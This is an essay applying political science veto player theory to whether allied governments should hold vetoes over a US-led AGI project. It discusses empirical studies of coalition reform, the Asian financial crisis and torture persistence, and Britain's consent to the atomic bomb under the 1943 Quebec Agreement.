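# Veto players and foreign vetoes over AGI decisions: protection against abuse and the cost of delay

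## What a veto player is, and what a foreign veto over AGI would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people do. Some proposals call for a single project to build it, led by the United States with allied governments as partners. A few would give those governments a vote on the project's major decisions, or even a veto, to guard against concentrated power. An American president who could use AGI without anyone else's consent might use it for private ends, and by then there might be nobody strong enough to object. Such abuse would be harder if Britain, Japan or the Netherlands had to agree first.

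A foreign government that can block a power grab may well be able to block many other decisions too, including urgent ones such as shutting down a model that has begun to behave dangerously. Political scientists have worked out in some detail how vetoes affect parliaments and presidents, and their theory partly answers whether foreign vetoes over AGI would mainly stop abuse or mainly cause delay. The rest of the answer comes from cases in which foreign governments have held vetoes, or something close to them, over serious matters: the American atomic bomb, resolutions of the UN Security Council, decisions in NATO and the European Union, and the satellite system Intelsat.

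### Where things stand in December 2026

No ally holds such a veto today. Private companies own the leading American models, and the newest federal arrangement for them is the White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) interprets the deal as meaning that the United States will stick with self-regulation.

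The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) carries a report from the news site Semafor that still calls the accord nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor can complain, but the nonbinding accord gives neither auditors nor foreign governments the power to stop a training run.

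Several allied governments have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The United States did not, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and that the text sets no shared risk limits. Published lists of the signatory states differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and states that the list remains open. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which presumably joined after the first version was published.

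The developers who signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to have a way of shutting down models within their control. The declaration leaves safety standards to "competent national authorities", so France has no say over a company in San Francisco. The signers see value in exploring whether some cooperation mechanism would help with incident reporting. These commitments fall far short of a veto. The best guide to what a real veto would do is a theory that has nothing to do with AI.

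### Tsebelis's theory

George Tsebelis, then a political scientist at UCLA, set out the theory of veto players in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). He extended it to qualified majorities and agenda control in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) and developed it into a book, *Veto Players* (2002). He wanted to compare political systems that textbooks classify separately. Italy has a parliamentary system with many parties and the United States has a presidential system with two, but in both countries many people must agree before a law changes, so Tsebelis expected the two systems to behave alike.

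A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo, the policy already in force, can change. In Greece, parliament must vote to change a law. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two-thirds of each chamber override the president.

Each veto player accepts a proposal if it looks better than the status quo. The winset is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. The larger it is, the more reforms could pass. If it is empty, no reform can pass, even if most of the players are unhappy with the status quo. Tsebelis calls the difficulty of moving away from the status quo "policy stability."

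Policy stability increases with the number of veto players and the distance between their positions. A new veto player can rule out changes the others would accept but can't add any, so the winset, the set of changes they all accept, either shrinks or stays the same. When a veto player is a group, such as a parliament or council, stability also depends on how united it is internally, a more complicated effect discussed below.

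In Tsebelis's theory, policy is always hard to change when there are many veto players with distant views. But policy may also stay the same under a single veto player, because a ruler who could change everything may choose not to. Tsebelis says his conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary. Keeping allies out of an AGI project would therefore remove one source of delay, but would not by itself make Washington act quickly.

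Tsebelis also refuses to call stability good or bad. People who like the status quo will like whatever protects it. He thought this was almost a tautology and was surprised how often people ignored it. The point matters for an AGI project because the status quo might be a set of sound limits that a president wants to scrap, or a dangerous system that is already running.

### The winset on a scale from 0 to 100

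Suppose a scale measures how tightly the project must limit the use of its most capable system. At 0 there are no limits, and at 100 the system is switched off. The current limits are at 40. Each government has a favourite point on the scale and prefers proposals that are closer to it.

A government whose favourite point is 80 is 40 points from the status quo, so it will accept anything less than 40 points from 80. That range would run from 40 to 120, but the scale ends at 100. In general, a government at *x* accepts anything between the status quo *q* and 2*x* − *q*, the point equally far from *x* on the other side. The table adds governments one at a time, each with a veto.

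| Government added | What it would accept | What all of them would accept |
|---|---|---|
| at 80 | 40 to 120 | 40 to 100 |
| at 60 | 40 to 80 | 40 to 80 |
| at 45 | 40 to 50 | 40 to 50 |
| at 70 | 40 to 100 | 40 to 50 |
| at 35 | 30 to 40 | nothing |

The government at 45 wants tighter limits, like the two before it, but only slightly tighter, so its veto cuts the room for change from 40 points to 10. When every player is on the same side of the status quo, the winset is twice as wide as the gap between the status quo and the nearest player. The fourth veto, at 70, therefore doesn't narrow the winset further. The fifth veto blocks all change, although the government that holds it is hardly extreme. It wants limits a little looser than today's and is only 10 points from its nearest neighbour. But because it is on the other side of the status quo, the other four governments would reject any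 change it would accept, and the limits stay at 40 even though those four want them tighter.

Anyone who merely counted vetoes would have got this example wrong twice.

### Vetoes that change nothing

The harmless fourth veto illustrates what Tsebelis calls the absorption rule, under which a new veto player whose position lies among those of the existing ones has no effect on what can pass. The government at 70 stands between the ones at 45 and 80, and at least one of them would veto any change that it would veto. This holds wherever the status quo is. If the status quo is 90, the government at 80 accepts 70 to 90, the one at 45 accepts 0 to 90, and the one at 70 accepts 50 to 90. The overlap is 70 to 90 with or without the government at 70.

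When there is more than one issue, "among" means inside the shape formed by the outermost players' positions. Tsebelis proves the rule by contradiction. Suppose a newcomer blocks a proposal that all the existing players prefer to the status quo. A line midway between the proposal and the status quo, at right angles to the segment joining them, separates positions closer to the proposal from those closer to the status quo. The existing players are all on the proposal's side and the newcomer is on the other, so the newcomer cannot be among them.

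In his French example, a president who belongs to the parliamentary majority is absorbed by it and does not count as a separate veto player. François Mitterrand, a Socialist who for a time faced a right-wing majority, did have a separate veto over ordinances, which need the president's signature. When the government tried to act by ordinance, he refused to sign, and the majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. An AGI project could try to avoid its allies' veto in the same way, by reclassifying a major decision as a technical one.

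I think the absorption rule is the part of the theory that matters most for allied vetoes over AGI.

An ally whose position always falls between Washington's and another veto holder's neither protects against abuse nor causes delay, because both effects depend on the distance between veto holders' positions. James Madison made a similar point about two-chamber legislatures, in a line Tsebelis quotes: "the improbability of sinister combinations will be in proportion to the dissimilarity" of the two.

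However, the distance between governments' positions can vary from one decision to the next. An ally might agree closely with Washington on how to test a model but strongly oppose a president who wanted to use the model against political opponents. Its veto would then have no effect on routine decisions but would strongly constrain such a president, which is presumably what supporters of allied vetoes want. But a veto covers every issue the treaty puts under it. A government that agrees with the others about safety may disagree sharply about who gets the revenue or the computing power, and each added issue is another on which its position may fall outside the range of the others'.

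### When the allies vote as a council

Instead of holding separate vetoes, allies could sit on a council that decides by vote, and the council as a whole would then be the veto player. Suppose the same five governments, at 35, 45, 60, 70 and 80, form such a council, with the status quo still at 40. If three votes are enough, the governments at 60, 70 and 80 can pass anything up to 80. If four are required, they need the government at 45 and can go no higher than 50. If the vote must be unanimous, the council cannot move from 40.

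A qualified majority requires more votes than a simple majority but fewer than unanimity. Tsebelis shows that the winset shrinks as the threshold rises. Under a qualified majority the winset can also be empty, which almost never happens under simple majority when a decision involves several issues.

The effect of a body's internal unity depends on its voting rule. Under simple majority, it is easier to get a change through a divided body, because a proposer who fails with one coalition can try another. Tsebelis uses this to explain why Bill Clinton's ambitious health plan failed in Congress while smaller changes later passed. Under a qualified majority, it is easier to get a change through a united body. The member whose vote completes the majority is some way from the centre, and holds the others back less when members' views are more alike. A council of allies with a high voting threshold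 therefore needs like-minded members to act.

The threshold in practice may also differ from the one on paper. Suppose a rule requires a majority of all members, not just those present. If a quarter of them are absent, a proposal needs two-thirds of those present. If a third are absent it needs three-quarters, and if half are absent it needs every vote. A member who votes no on principle has a similar effect. In a body of six, the four votes required must then come from the other five. Tsebelis counts the filibuster in the US Senate as another case, since it lets 41 of 100 senators hold up a bill that a majority supports.

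### Who writes the proposal

The winset contains everything that could pass. A player who can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer is an agenda setter, and will pick the point in the winset that it likes best. With only the governments at 80 and 60 holding vetoes, the winset runs from 40 to 80. The limit ends up at 80 if the first government writes the proposal and at 60 if the second does. If the government at 45 also has a veto, either of the other two would propose 50, the most they can get, so it hardly matters which of them writes the proposal. Tsebelis states the general rule that the smaller the winset, the less advantage the agenda setter has.

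In an American-led project, the proposals would most likely come from the project's managers or the White House, and the allies would only answer yes or no. This would give the allies little power to direct the project. Tsebelis cites Livy's history of Rome, in which the tribunes of the plebs lose respect because they can only protest by veto while the other party holds executive power. Allies with only a veto could block a dangerous use of AGI, but they could not require a safety test that nobody in Washington had proposed.

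Tsebelis leaves payments and promises between players out of his theory, arguing that with enough of them almost any outcome becomes acceptable. This omission matters for an alliance because governments trade favours all the time, and the United States has a lot to offer, from military protection to advanced chips. A reluctant ally might agree to a proposal in return for a modest favour, whether the proposal was an urgent fix or an abuse.

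The basic model also simplifies what happens after a deadlock by assuming that nothing changes. Tsebelis argues that when a political system cannot produce decisions, judges and bureaucrats make more of them on their own. In an AGI project, those people would be the engineers and managers with access to the system. A deadlocked council could therefore leave more power with the small group that the vetoes were supposed to restrain.

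### The default

A failed vote does not always leave the status quo in place, because a budget can run out, a licence can expire, or a temporary ban can lapse. The default is what happens if nobody reaches a decision, and Tsebelis concedes in a footnote that "winset of the default outcome" would be more exact than "winset of the status quo". He keeps the simpler term because the default and the status quo are usually the same. He cites a study of 541 bills in eighteen West European countries, in which parliaments held a final vote between the bill and the status quo 73 per cent of the time.

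In the model Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal present in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), a proposer can get more from the people who must consent when the default, which takes effect if they refuse, is worse for them. An official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fixed default amount. A voter who would like to spend 60 will accept a budget of up to 80 if the default is 40, and up to 100 if the default is 20.

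The table below illustrates the extent of this with the five deadlocked governments from the earlier example. Each keeps its position and its veto.

| If they fail to agree | What all five would accept |
|---|---|
| the limits stay at 40 | nothing |
| all limits lapse (0) | 0 to 70 |
| the system is switched off (100) | 60 to 100 |

If the current limits stay in place when the governments fail to agree, the government at 35 can refuse any change. If the system is switched off instead, that government has to accept limits of at least 60, because the government at 80 would prefer a shutdown to anything lower. An expiry date can do as much to break a deadlock as removing a veto, and it favors whichever government minds the outcome of no agreement least.

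It also makes abuse possible. A White House that could make the default worse, say by threatening to dissolve the project and carry on alone, would be in the position of Romer and Rosenthal's official. The allies would still have their vetoes, but using them would leave the allies worse off than accepting what the White House proposed.

### Action and restraint

"Major decisions require the consent of every member" sounds like a single rule. Depending on the default, it creates two quite different powers.

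A veto over action is the power to refuse permission. If the project needs every ally's agreement to release a model or hand it to the armed forces, one ally can block either step. A veto over restraint is the power to refuse a limit, a halt or a correction. If the project needs every ally's agreement to withdraw a model that is already running, one ally can keep it running. Supporters of foreign vetoes tend to picture the veto over action, while critics who worry about emergencies often picture the veto over restraint, so the two groups may disagree less than it seems.

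A veto over action stops an abuse only if the abuse has to be put to a vote. A president who secretly orders engineers to build loyalty to himself into a model never holds a vote, so the allies have nothing to veto. Once they find out, they need the power to impose a halt, but under a rule of unanimous consent the president's own government could use its veto to block one.

Tsebelis defines a veto player as one whose consent is necessary for a change, and a treaty alone does not make an ally's consent necessary. If the data centres are in the United States and American staff hold the passwords, an ally's refusal constrains Washington only to the extent that ignoring it would harm American interests.

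### What a stricter rule costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offered a way to choose between voting rules. They imagined a person deciding how many members of a group must agree before it can act, without knowing which side of future votes he will be on. He weighs the harm he suffers when others outvote him against the time and trouble of reaching agreement. The harm falls as the required number rises, and it disappears under unanimity because he can refuse anything that hurts him. The time and trouble increase with the required number, and they climb steeply near unanimity because each remaining member knows the group needs his agreement and can hold out for a better deal.

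If *E*(*k*) is the expected cost of being outvoted when *k* members must agree, and *D*(*k*) is the cost of deciding, the best rule is the *k* that minimizes *E*(*k*) + *D*(*k*). This need not be a simple majority. The best *k* is high when a bad decision could ruin a member, and low when the group must act often and the stakes are small. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expected different rules for different kinds of decision.

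The scheme is harder to apply to AGI because both costs could be enormous. It also assumes that doing nothing hurts nobody. Otherwise, requiring unanimity would not eliminate the harm from being outvoted. If a dangerous system is already running and one member refuses to stop it, the others suffer from the group's failure to act, and a stricter voting rule makes that failure more likely. The argument therefore favours a high threshold for permission to act and, at least where a mistaken halt does less harm than a mistaken delay, a low threshold for stopping something.

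The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes (2014) applied the same trade-off to international organisations. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) summarises their argument, though Forethought describes the overview as a rough research note that draws heavily on conversations with language models. Posner and Sykes argue that a higher threshold raises decision costs because more states must agree, and lowers "exploitation costs" because fewer states can end up on the losing side. They also consider how much the members differ in what they gain or lose from collective decisions, and how patient they are.

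From this they predict that similar states and patient states will accept lower voting thresholds. The usual reasoning is that a patient member can accept losing a vote today because it expects to win others later. Richer states tend to be more patient, so a club of rich countries should be more willing to let a majority decide than a poor or mixed club. On that reasoning, America's wealthy allies look like good candidates for majority voting.

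But this logic depends on a long run of votes with roughly similar stakes. A vote on who controls AGI might matter more than all later votes combined, and a government that lost it could not count on making up the loss. States seem to take this into account. In Blake and Payton's dataset of roughly 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, which Forethought also summarises, security organisations and smaller organisations were more likely to require unanimity. Technical unions in the nineteenth century had adopted majority voting early, partly because their powers were narrow enough for governments to risk being outvoted. A US-led AGI project would be a small group of mostly rich countries with a technical job, and it would also be a security organisation, perhaps the most consequential one its members had ever joined.

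## What studies have measured about veto players

Tsebelis's theory predicts that policy will change less when the people who must agree are further apart in their views. Most tests of this prediction use coalition governments, because parties publish manifestos and parliaments publish laws. Too few foreign governments have held a veto over another country's project for similar statistical tests, so the domestic results are the nearest substitute.

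### Major laws in Western Europe

In the standard test, Tsebelis (1999, *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*) counted significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. He drew them from an International Labour Organization database and a legal encyclopedia. Governments passed fewer of these laws and decrees when the coalition parties were further apart ideologically. They passed more when they stayed in office longer and when their views differed more from the previous government's, presumably because they then had more to undo.

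The sample was only 75 laws, about one per country every two years. When Tsebelis separated the governments by type, ideological distance had a statistically significant effect only in minimal winning cabinets, coalitions that lose their majority if any party leaves. With so few laws, it was hard to tell whether the effect was absent in other governments or just too small to detect.

*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) used far more data. From more than 1,000 country reports, mostly by the Economist Intelligence Unit, it recorded about 5,600 social, labour, economic and tax reforms in thirteen countries over twenty years, an average of more than twenty per country each year. It then compared each year's count with the distance between the most extreme parties in government, estimated from election manifestos.

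The results across all governments did not support the theory. Governments introduced more reforms when the economy was doing badly and when they differed more from their predecessors, but the distance between coalition parties had no reliable effect. Greater distance reduced reform only in minimal winning cabinets, the type of government in Tsebelis's small sample.

The type of government might matter because only in a minimal winning cabinet is the agreement of every governing party both necessary and sufficient to win a vote in parliament. An oversized coalition contains at least one party it could do without, so the others can overrule that party and keep their majority. The parties in a minority government can all agree and still lose the vote. The theory therefore seems to work where the vetoes are real, and it may not apply to an ally whose veto exists only on paper. Partners that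 the United States could carry on without are in much the same position as the spare party in an oversized coalition.

Tsebelis argued that spare parties should count as veto players anyway, because a government that ignores its partners suffers politically. Angelova and colleagues recount that the political scientist Kaare Strøm doubted this. A small party with extreme views has little to gain by resigning, since it would lose its posts and the government would survive. An ally threatening to leave an AGI project would face a similar problem, because leaving would probably end its access to the technology and might not even slow the project down.

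The larger study has weaknesses too. It counts each measure in a package separately, so a five-day qualification period for unemployment benefit counts as much as a far bigger change. It also estimates the status quo from the average position of the governments of the previous four years. Such rough measurements can hide a real effect, so the null result for other types of government is not conclusive.

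Other tests have had mixed results. *Constraining Ministerial Power* (Becher 2009) examined labour market reforms in twenty industrial democracies from 1973 to 2000 and found that veto players limited ministers' ability to move policy towards their own party's goals. The finding is relevant to abuse as well as delay, because a minister who controls the agenda resembles, on a smaller scale, the leader whom allied vetoes would have to restrain. But a study of Irish bills from 1949 to 2000 found only a marginal effect of ideological distance, and a study of how seventeen democracies ratified international labour conventions found no support for the theory.

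### The financial crisis of 1997

A yearly count of reforms is a poor guide to how governments behave in an emergency. MacIntyre (2001), in *Institutions and Investors*, studied four neighbouring countries during the Asian financial crisis. Thailand had at least six veto players, because it was governed by coalitions of six or more parties, any of which could bring the government down. The Philippines had three: the president and the two chambers of Congress. Malaysia had one, the leadership of the ruling party, and Indonesia had one, President Suharto.

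Thailand's government took office in late 1996 promising to cut spending and repair the financial sector. The finance minister, Amnuay Virawan, got his first cuts through the cabinet, but his coalition partners resisted further cuts that would have cost them prized public works projects. The dispute helped end his tenure. The government also failed to deal with the country's ailing finance companies, and in July 1997 the currency collapsed.

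Suharto needed no one's agreement to change policy. When Indonesia's currency came under pressure, his government raised interest rates, froze spending for two weeks and postponed expensive building projects, and market commentators applauded. In October it agreed a rescue of up to $23 billion with the International Monetary Fund and almost immediately began closing sixteen banks. Then Suharto signed a decree reviving many of the projects he had just postponed or put under review. One of his sons, whose bank had been closed, soon announced that he had taken over another. The central bank lent huge sums to failing banks, and well-connected owners moved the money abroad. The economy shrank by 13 per cent in 1998.

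Malaysia also switched policies, from the expansionary approach of the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, to an austerity programme from his finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, and back again. Mahathir eventually dismissed Anwar, who was soon in jail. The Philippines acted more slowly than Indonesia but kept to a steady course, and its investment fell least, although its credit rating in September 1996 had been the lowest of the four.

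MacIntyre concludes that the risk to investors follows a U-shaped curve, because policy can change too easily with very few veto players and can hardly change at all with very many. Indonesia gives reason to doubt that a president without foreign partners would at least be decisive. The lack of constraint that let Suharto act quickly also let him reverse himself, partly to benefit his family and friends. Thailand's experience should concern those who favor more veto players, since its coalition partners used their vetoes to protect their own spending while the economy collapsed.

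Four countries are too few to establish a curve, and MacIntyre concedes that "nothing can be strongly demonstrated" from them. His counts also depend on judgement. He treats Malaysia's ruling coalition of more than a dozen parties as one player, although two of its leaders spent months undoing each other's policies. He counts the Thai parties separately because they were competing for public money, although they barely differed in ideology. The curve also has no numbers on it. A project with eight allied vetoes would have more veto players than Thailand, but if most of the allies held positions between those of the others, their vetoes would add no delay.

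An emergency might also make veto holders more willing to agree. The finding that European governments reform more in recessions is consistent with this, but it could equally mean that ministers propose more reforms when times are bad.

### Why vetoes can keep an abuse going

In *What Stops the Torture?*, Conrad and Moore (2010) studied what makes governments stop using torture, an abuse on which researchers have data from many countries. A state that tortures in one year has a 93 per cent chance of doing so in the next. If that chance stayed the same, about half of such states would torture every year for the next ten years. States rarely stop while they face violent dissent. Once the violence ends, states with more veto points (places where someone can block a decision) are less likely to stop.

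The theory would predict this result if torture has become the status quo, though it is awkward for anyone who thinks of vetoes mainly as protection. Governments seldom put torture to a vote. Interrogators start doing it, and their superiors encourage them or look away, so there may never be a proposal for anyone to veto. Stopping torture, however, can require measures that veto holders must approve. Conrad and Moore focus on the relationship between leaders and the people who guard and question prisoners, and on whether leaders will support institutions that discourage them from torturing. An inspectorate with access to the prisons, for example, may need a new law and a budget, and each veto holder can refuse.

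The study covers only states that had already started torturing, so it cannot measure how many governments never started because somebody was in a position to object.

The evidence on prevention is more favourable to vetoes. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights* reports that separated powers and independent courts, along with elections and free expression, tend to reduce human rights violations, but fail to limit torture when a democracy faces violent dissent. *The Puzzle of Abu Ghraib*, which draws on data from 146 countries, argues that vetoes have a much weaker effect on torture when a state faces a violent challenge. A president who wanted to use AGI against domestic opponents would presumably claim there was an emergency, which is when domestic vetoes seem to protect people least. A foreign government might be harder to panic, unless it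 felt threatened too.

Studies of property and the rule of law also support vetoes. Economic historians such as Douglass North have argued that investment grew in Europe after new political institutions constrained rulers, because investors could trust that rulers would not change their minds. The political scientists Josephine Andrews and Gabriella Montinola (2004) found a stronger rule of law in emerging democracies with more veto players. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* finds that democracies make significant constitutional amendments only where the amendment rules are not too rigid, though flexible rules do not guarantee such amendments. Rigid rules can therefore protect a limit on presidential power, but they would protect a bad clause equally well.

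These findings are compatible with the one on torture, because a veto makes the status quo harder to change. It hinders a ruler who wants to seize property in a country that respects it, but it also hinders reformers where officials already torture. In an AGI project, an ally's veto over action would work as in the property case, and its veto over restraint as in the torture case.

### Must a reliable government be a slow one?

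Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010) argue that a government does not have to choose between keeping its commitments and adapting to events. Their Inter-American Development Bank working paper, *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, disputes the assumption, shared by many researchers, that extra veto players help with the first at the expense of the second. They call a policy adaptable if it responds adequately to economic shocks, and stable if it does not change for other reasons. By those definitions a country's policies could be both, and Chile's seem to be more adaptable and more stable than Argentina's.

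A study of many countries, which controlled for income, region and legal tradition, found no negative correlation between stability and adaptability. It also found that countries with more veto players did not adapt worse. The study describes its evidence on veto players as preliminary, and countries differ in so many other ways that a real effect could easily be missed.

Their explanation depends on what veto players expect to happen later. One model has two periods, and whoever holds the vetoes in the first can make a policy impossible to change in the second. A player that may soon lose its seat is tempted to do this because its rivals could otherwise undo the policy. With more seats, each player is more likely to hold one in the second period and so has less reason to make policies permanent. Adding seats therefore means that more people must agree to a change, but also that fewer policies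 are beyond changing.

In a second model, the game continues indefinitely. Players can then cooperate on changes that help everyone, because a player who takes advantage of the others now may lose more from reduced cooperation later than it gains. Under some conditions, extra veto players make breaking the arrangement less attractive.

This is a point in favour of allied vetoes that critics tend to miss. Allies with a secure vote on future decisions would have less reason to insist on rigid limits in the founding treaty, and a treaty that gave them no vote might be harder to adapt. But in the models everyone benefits from adjusting to a shock, which may not be true when an unsafe system is making one member rich. The second model also applies only if governments care enough about future rounds, and a government that expected to control AGI alone after one successful betrayal would not care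 much about them.

### Who counts, and what they want

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, Ganghof (2003) takes it as obvious that people with a veto will use it to further their interests. He worries that researchers can make almost any outcome fit this idea, because they have to decide who the veto players are, whether they are alike in other respects, and what they want. If researchers infer a government's wishes from its actions, they cannot then use those wishes to explain the same actions.

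One of Ganghof's examples is British pension reform. A powerful government made concessions, which one researcher explained by splitting the executive into several veto players. Ganghof suggests that the government may simply have formed a better idea of how much the reform would hurt it. Another example is an index of constitutional obstacles to welfare spending that gives double weight to strong federalism and strong second chambers. This raises the scores of the United States and Switzerland, the two countries that best support the argument. He warns that with so many competing indices, at least one is likely to correlate with whatever a researcher wants to explain.

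One reply is to fix the counting rule in advance. MacIntyre counts only players with formal power to block legislation, because a researcher who includes informal ones can add them after seeing the result. His count therefore leaves out armies, business groups and student protesters. Tsebelis also uses a fixed rule, under which every party in government counts. This rule prevents cheating, but it failed in the larger European sample. Manifestos partly solve the problem of preferences because parties publish them before taking office, although parties may not mean everything they print.

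The trading of favours, which Tsebelis leaves out of his theory, is harder to deal with. Ganghof points out that even many veto players could easily strike a deal if they cared about different things. An Independent Institute review of Tsebelis's book treats a veto as a kind of property that its owner can exchange for political favours. On this view, an extra veto player means that more favours must be traded to reach a decision, but doesn't necessarily prevent one. Thailand suggests a limit to such trading. Its coalition partners were used to exchanging support for public money, but in 1997 the government had to cut public spending.

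### From parliaments to allied governments

The direction of these results probably applies to allied governments better than their size does. Researchers can place coalition parties on a left–right scale, but no manifesto shows how far apart Washington and The Hague would be on switching off a profitable model. The European studies count laws by the year, and even the Asian crisis took months to unfold, whereas governments might have to stop a dangerous AI system within hours. An ally may also have a coalition government, so a Dutch veto could in effect give several Dutch parties a veto each.

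A constitution and courts usually protect a domestic veto, while an ally's veto depends on a treaty and perhaps on the ally supplying something the United States needs, such as chip-making equipment. Even constitutional vetoes do not always last. Denmark, for example, abolished its upper house. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) find that restrictive veto institutions are more likely to be weakened or abolished, unless their membership consistently resembles that of the body they check. Studies of surviving vetoes may therefore understate how obstructive a new one would be. They may also overstate how long it would last, because Washington would have a reason to remove an allied veto that often frustrated it.

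## Britain's say over the American atomic bomb, 1943–1948

In August 1943 the United States promised in writing not to use the atomic bomb against anyone without Britain's consent. This is the closest precedent for an allied veto over AGI, because the weapon was decisive and the Americans were building it mostly with their own money in their own factories. The veto lasted less than four and a half years, during which the question of using the bomb came up once and Britain consented.

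### The bargain at Quebec

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) in secret on 19 August. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against third parties "without each other's consent". They also agreed not to tell anyone else about the work unless both approved. The restrictions applied to both countries, but only the United States was likely to have a bomb before the war ended, so the consent clause mainly restrained Washington.

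A Combined Policy Committee in Washington supervised the joint work, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. Its job was to agree a programme, allocate scarce materials and settle questions about what the agreement meant. The agreement gave the Committee no voting rule and did not specify how a government should give or refuse consent to an attack.

Britain's contribution was mostly scientific. In 1941 a British committee known as Maud concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and might be ready in about two years, and its findings helped persuade Roosevelt to expand the American project. Andrew Brown, in a history of the two countries' nuclear cooperation, recounts how Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that wartime Britain could not build the plants to produce the explosive material. Anderson called the British lead in research "a dwindling asset",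 so Britain's bargaining power would decline as the Americans learned what its scientists knew. To get the deal, Churchill also gave up future profits by disclaiming any interest in postwar industrial uses of atomic energy beyond what the president considered fair.

### Nine weeks to say yes

Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, follows the British decision through the archives. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the Committee, warned London that the Americans would soon need its views on using the bomb. Anderson asked Churchill for comments on 2 May. Churchill sent a short reply on 21 May, and Anderson drafted instructions for Wilson the same day. Churchill returned the draft with minor changes on 18 June. Wilson asked for final confirmation on 28 June, and on 1 July Churchill put his initials to it. (Ruane, in *Winston Churchill, the atomic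 bomb and the end of the war*, dates the approval to 2 July.)

The Committee met at the Pentagon on the morning of 4 July. Its two secretaries, Bundy and Makins (1945), recorded in *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* that Wilson said the British government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan. The Committee took note and moved on to the next item. The first test of a bomb took place twelve days later in the New Mexico desert.

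The veto delayed nothing, because there was not yet a bomb to drop. But the British took 65 days to get from Wilson's warning to the Committee's minute, and they spent 47 of those days waiting for Churchill to deal with the papers. If the Americans had needed an answer within a week, his inattention could have delayed them, though they might have gone ahead without one.

The veto did not prompt a review either. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, he and Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb on Japan "after mature consideration". In London, Churchill and Anderson discussed the proper form for giving consent, but hardly anyone discussed whether to give it. Britain was also in the middle of a general election, with polling day on 5 July 1945, the day after the Combined Policy Committee met. By 1953 Churchill had forgotten the details and asked his science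 adviser, Lord Cherwell, to remind him. Cherwell replied that, as far as he could tell, the question had never gone to the Cabinet or its Defence Committee, according to the historian Peter Hennessy, who quotes the answer in *The Nuclear Certificate*.

Churchill initialled his approval for any use of the bomb against Japan, with no conditions about targets, warnings or the number of bombs. Britain therefore had no veto left for the rest of the war against Japan. Hymans points out that the approval covered both Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and would have covered more cities if the Americans had wanted to bomb them. According to Ruane, the Americans had chosen the first target by June without asking London.

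Britain's consent to the use of the bomb outlasted the government that gave it. Churchill lost the election and left office on 26 July, eleven days before Hiroshima. His successor, Clement Attlee, had served in the wartime coalition but later recalled knowing nothing about the bomb's effects except that it was larger than an ordinary one. Truman apparently told him in a letter on 1 August that it was ready. *The Nuclear Certificate* leaves open how much Attlee knew about the Quebec Agreement or Churchill's approval. He would almost certainly have agreed anyway. The History of Government blog's *What's the context* (2015) observes that the new Labour government wanted an early end to the war as much as Churchill had.

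### Why Britain agreed so easily

The official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing thought Britain was too weak to do anything else. The Americans dominated the Pacific war, and British ministers hoped that making no trouble over the bomb would help preserve atomic cooperation afterwards. Ruane's account gives this view some support. When Churchill's advisers made discreet enquiries in Washington, they learned to their dismay that the Quebec Agreement did not bind Roosevelt's successor. Ruane considers the eventual request for consent more "a diplomatic courtesy" than the recognition of a duty. The State Department's editors later took the opposite view of the law, noting beside the minutes of 4 July that the agreement had required British concurrence.

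Ehrman's evidence includes the fact that the British Chiefs of Staff raised no objection. Hymans replies that Churchill had told them too little about the bomb for them to form an opinion. Churchill also acted as if he had some say in the Pacific. At the Potsdam conference on 18 July he urged Truman to soften the demand for Japan's unconditional surrender, as he had urged Roosevelt in February. Truman replied that the Japanese had lost any military honour at Pearl Harbor. Truman might have been more receptive if Churchill had raised the surrender terms before consenting to the bomb's use, but Churchill had given up the veto two weeks earlier without asking for anything in exchange.

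The American historians Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein saw Churchill as less passive. In their view, he wanted the bomb for the postwar world, as a deterrent to the Soviet Union and possibly a threat, but concentrated on its wartime use because the Americans would share the work only to help win the war. The best-known evidence is an outburst at Potsdam, in which he imagined telling the Russians that the Allies could "just blot out Moscow" and several other cities.

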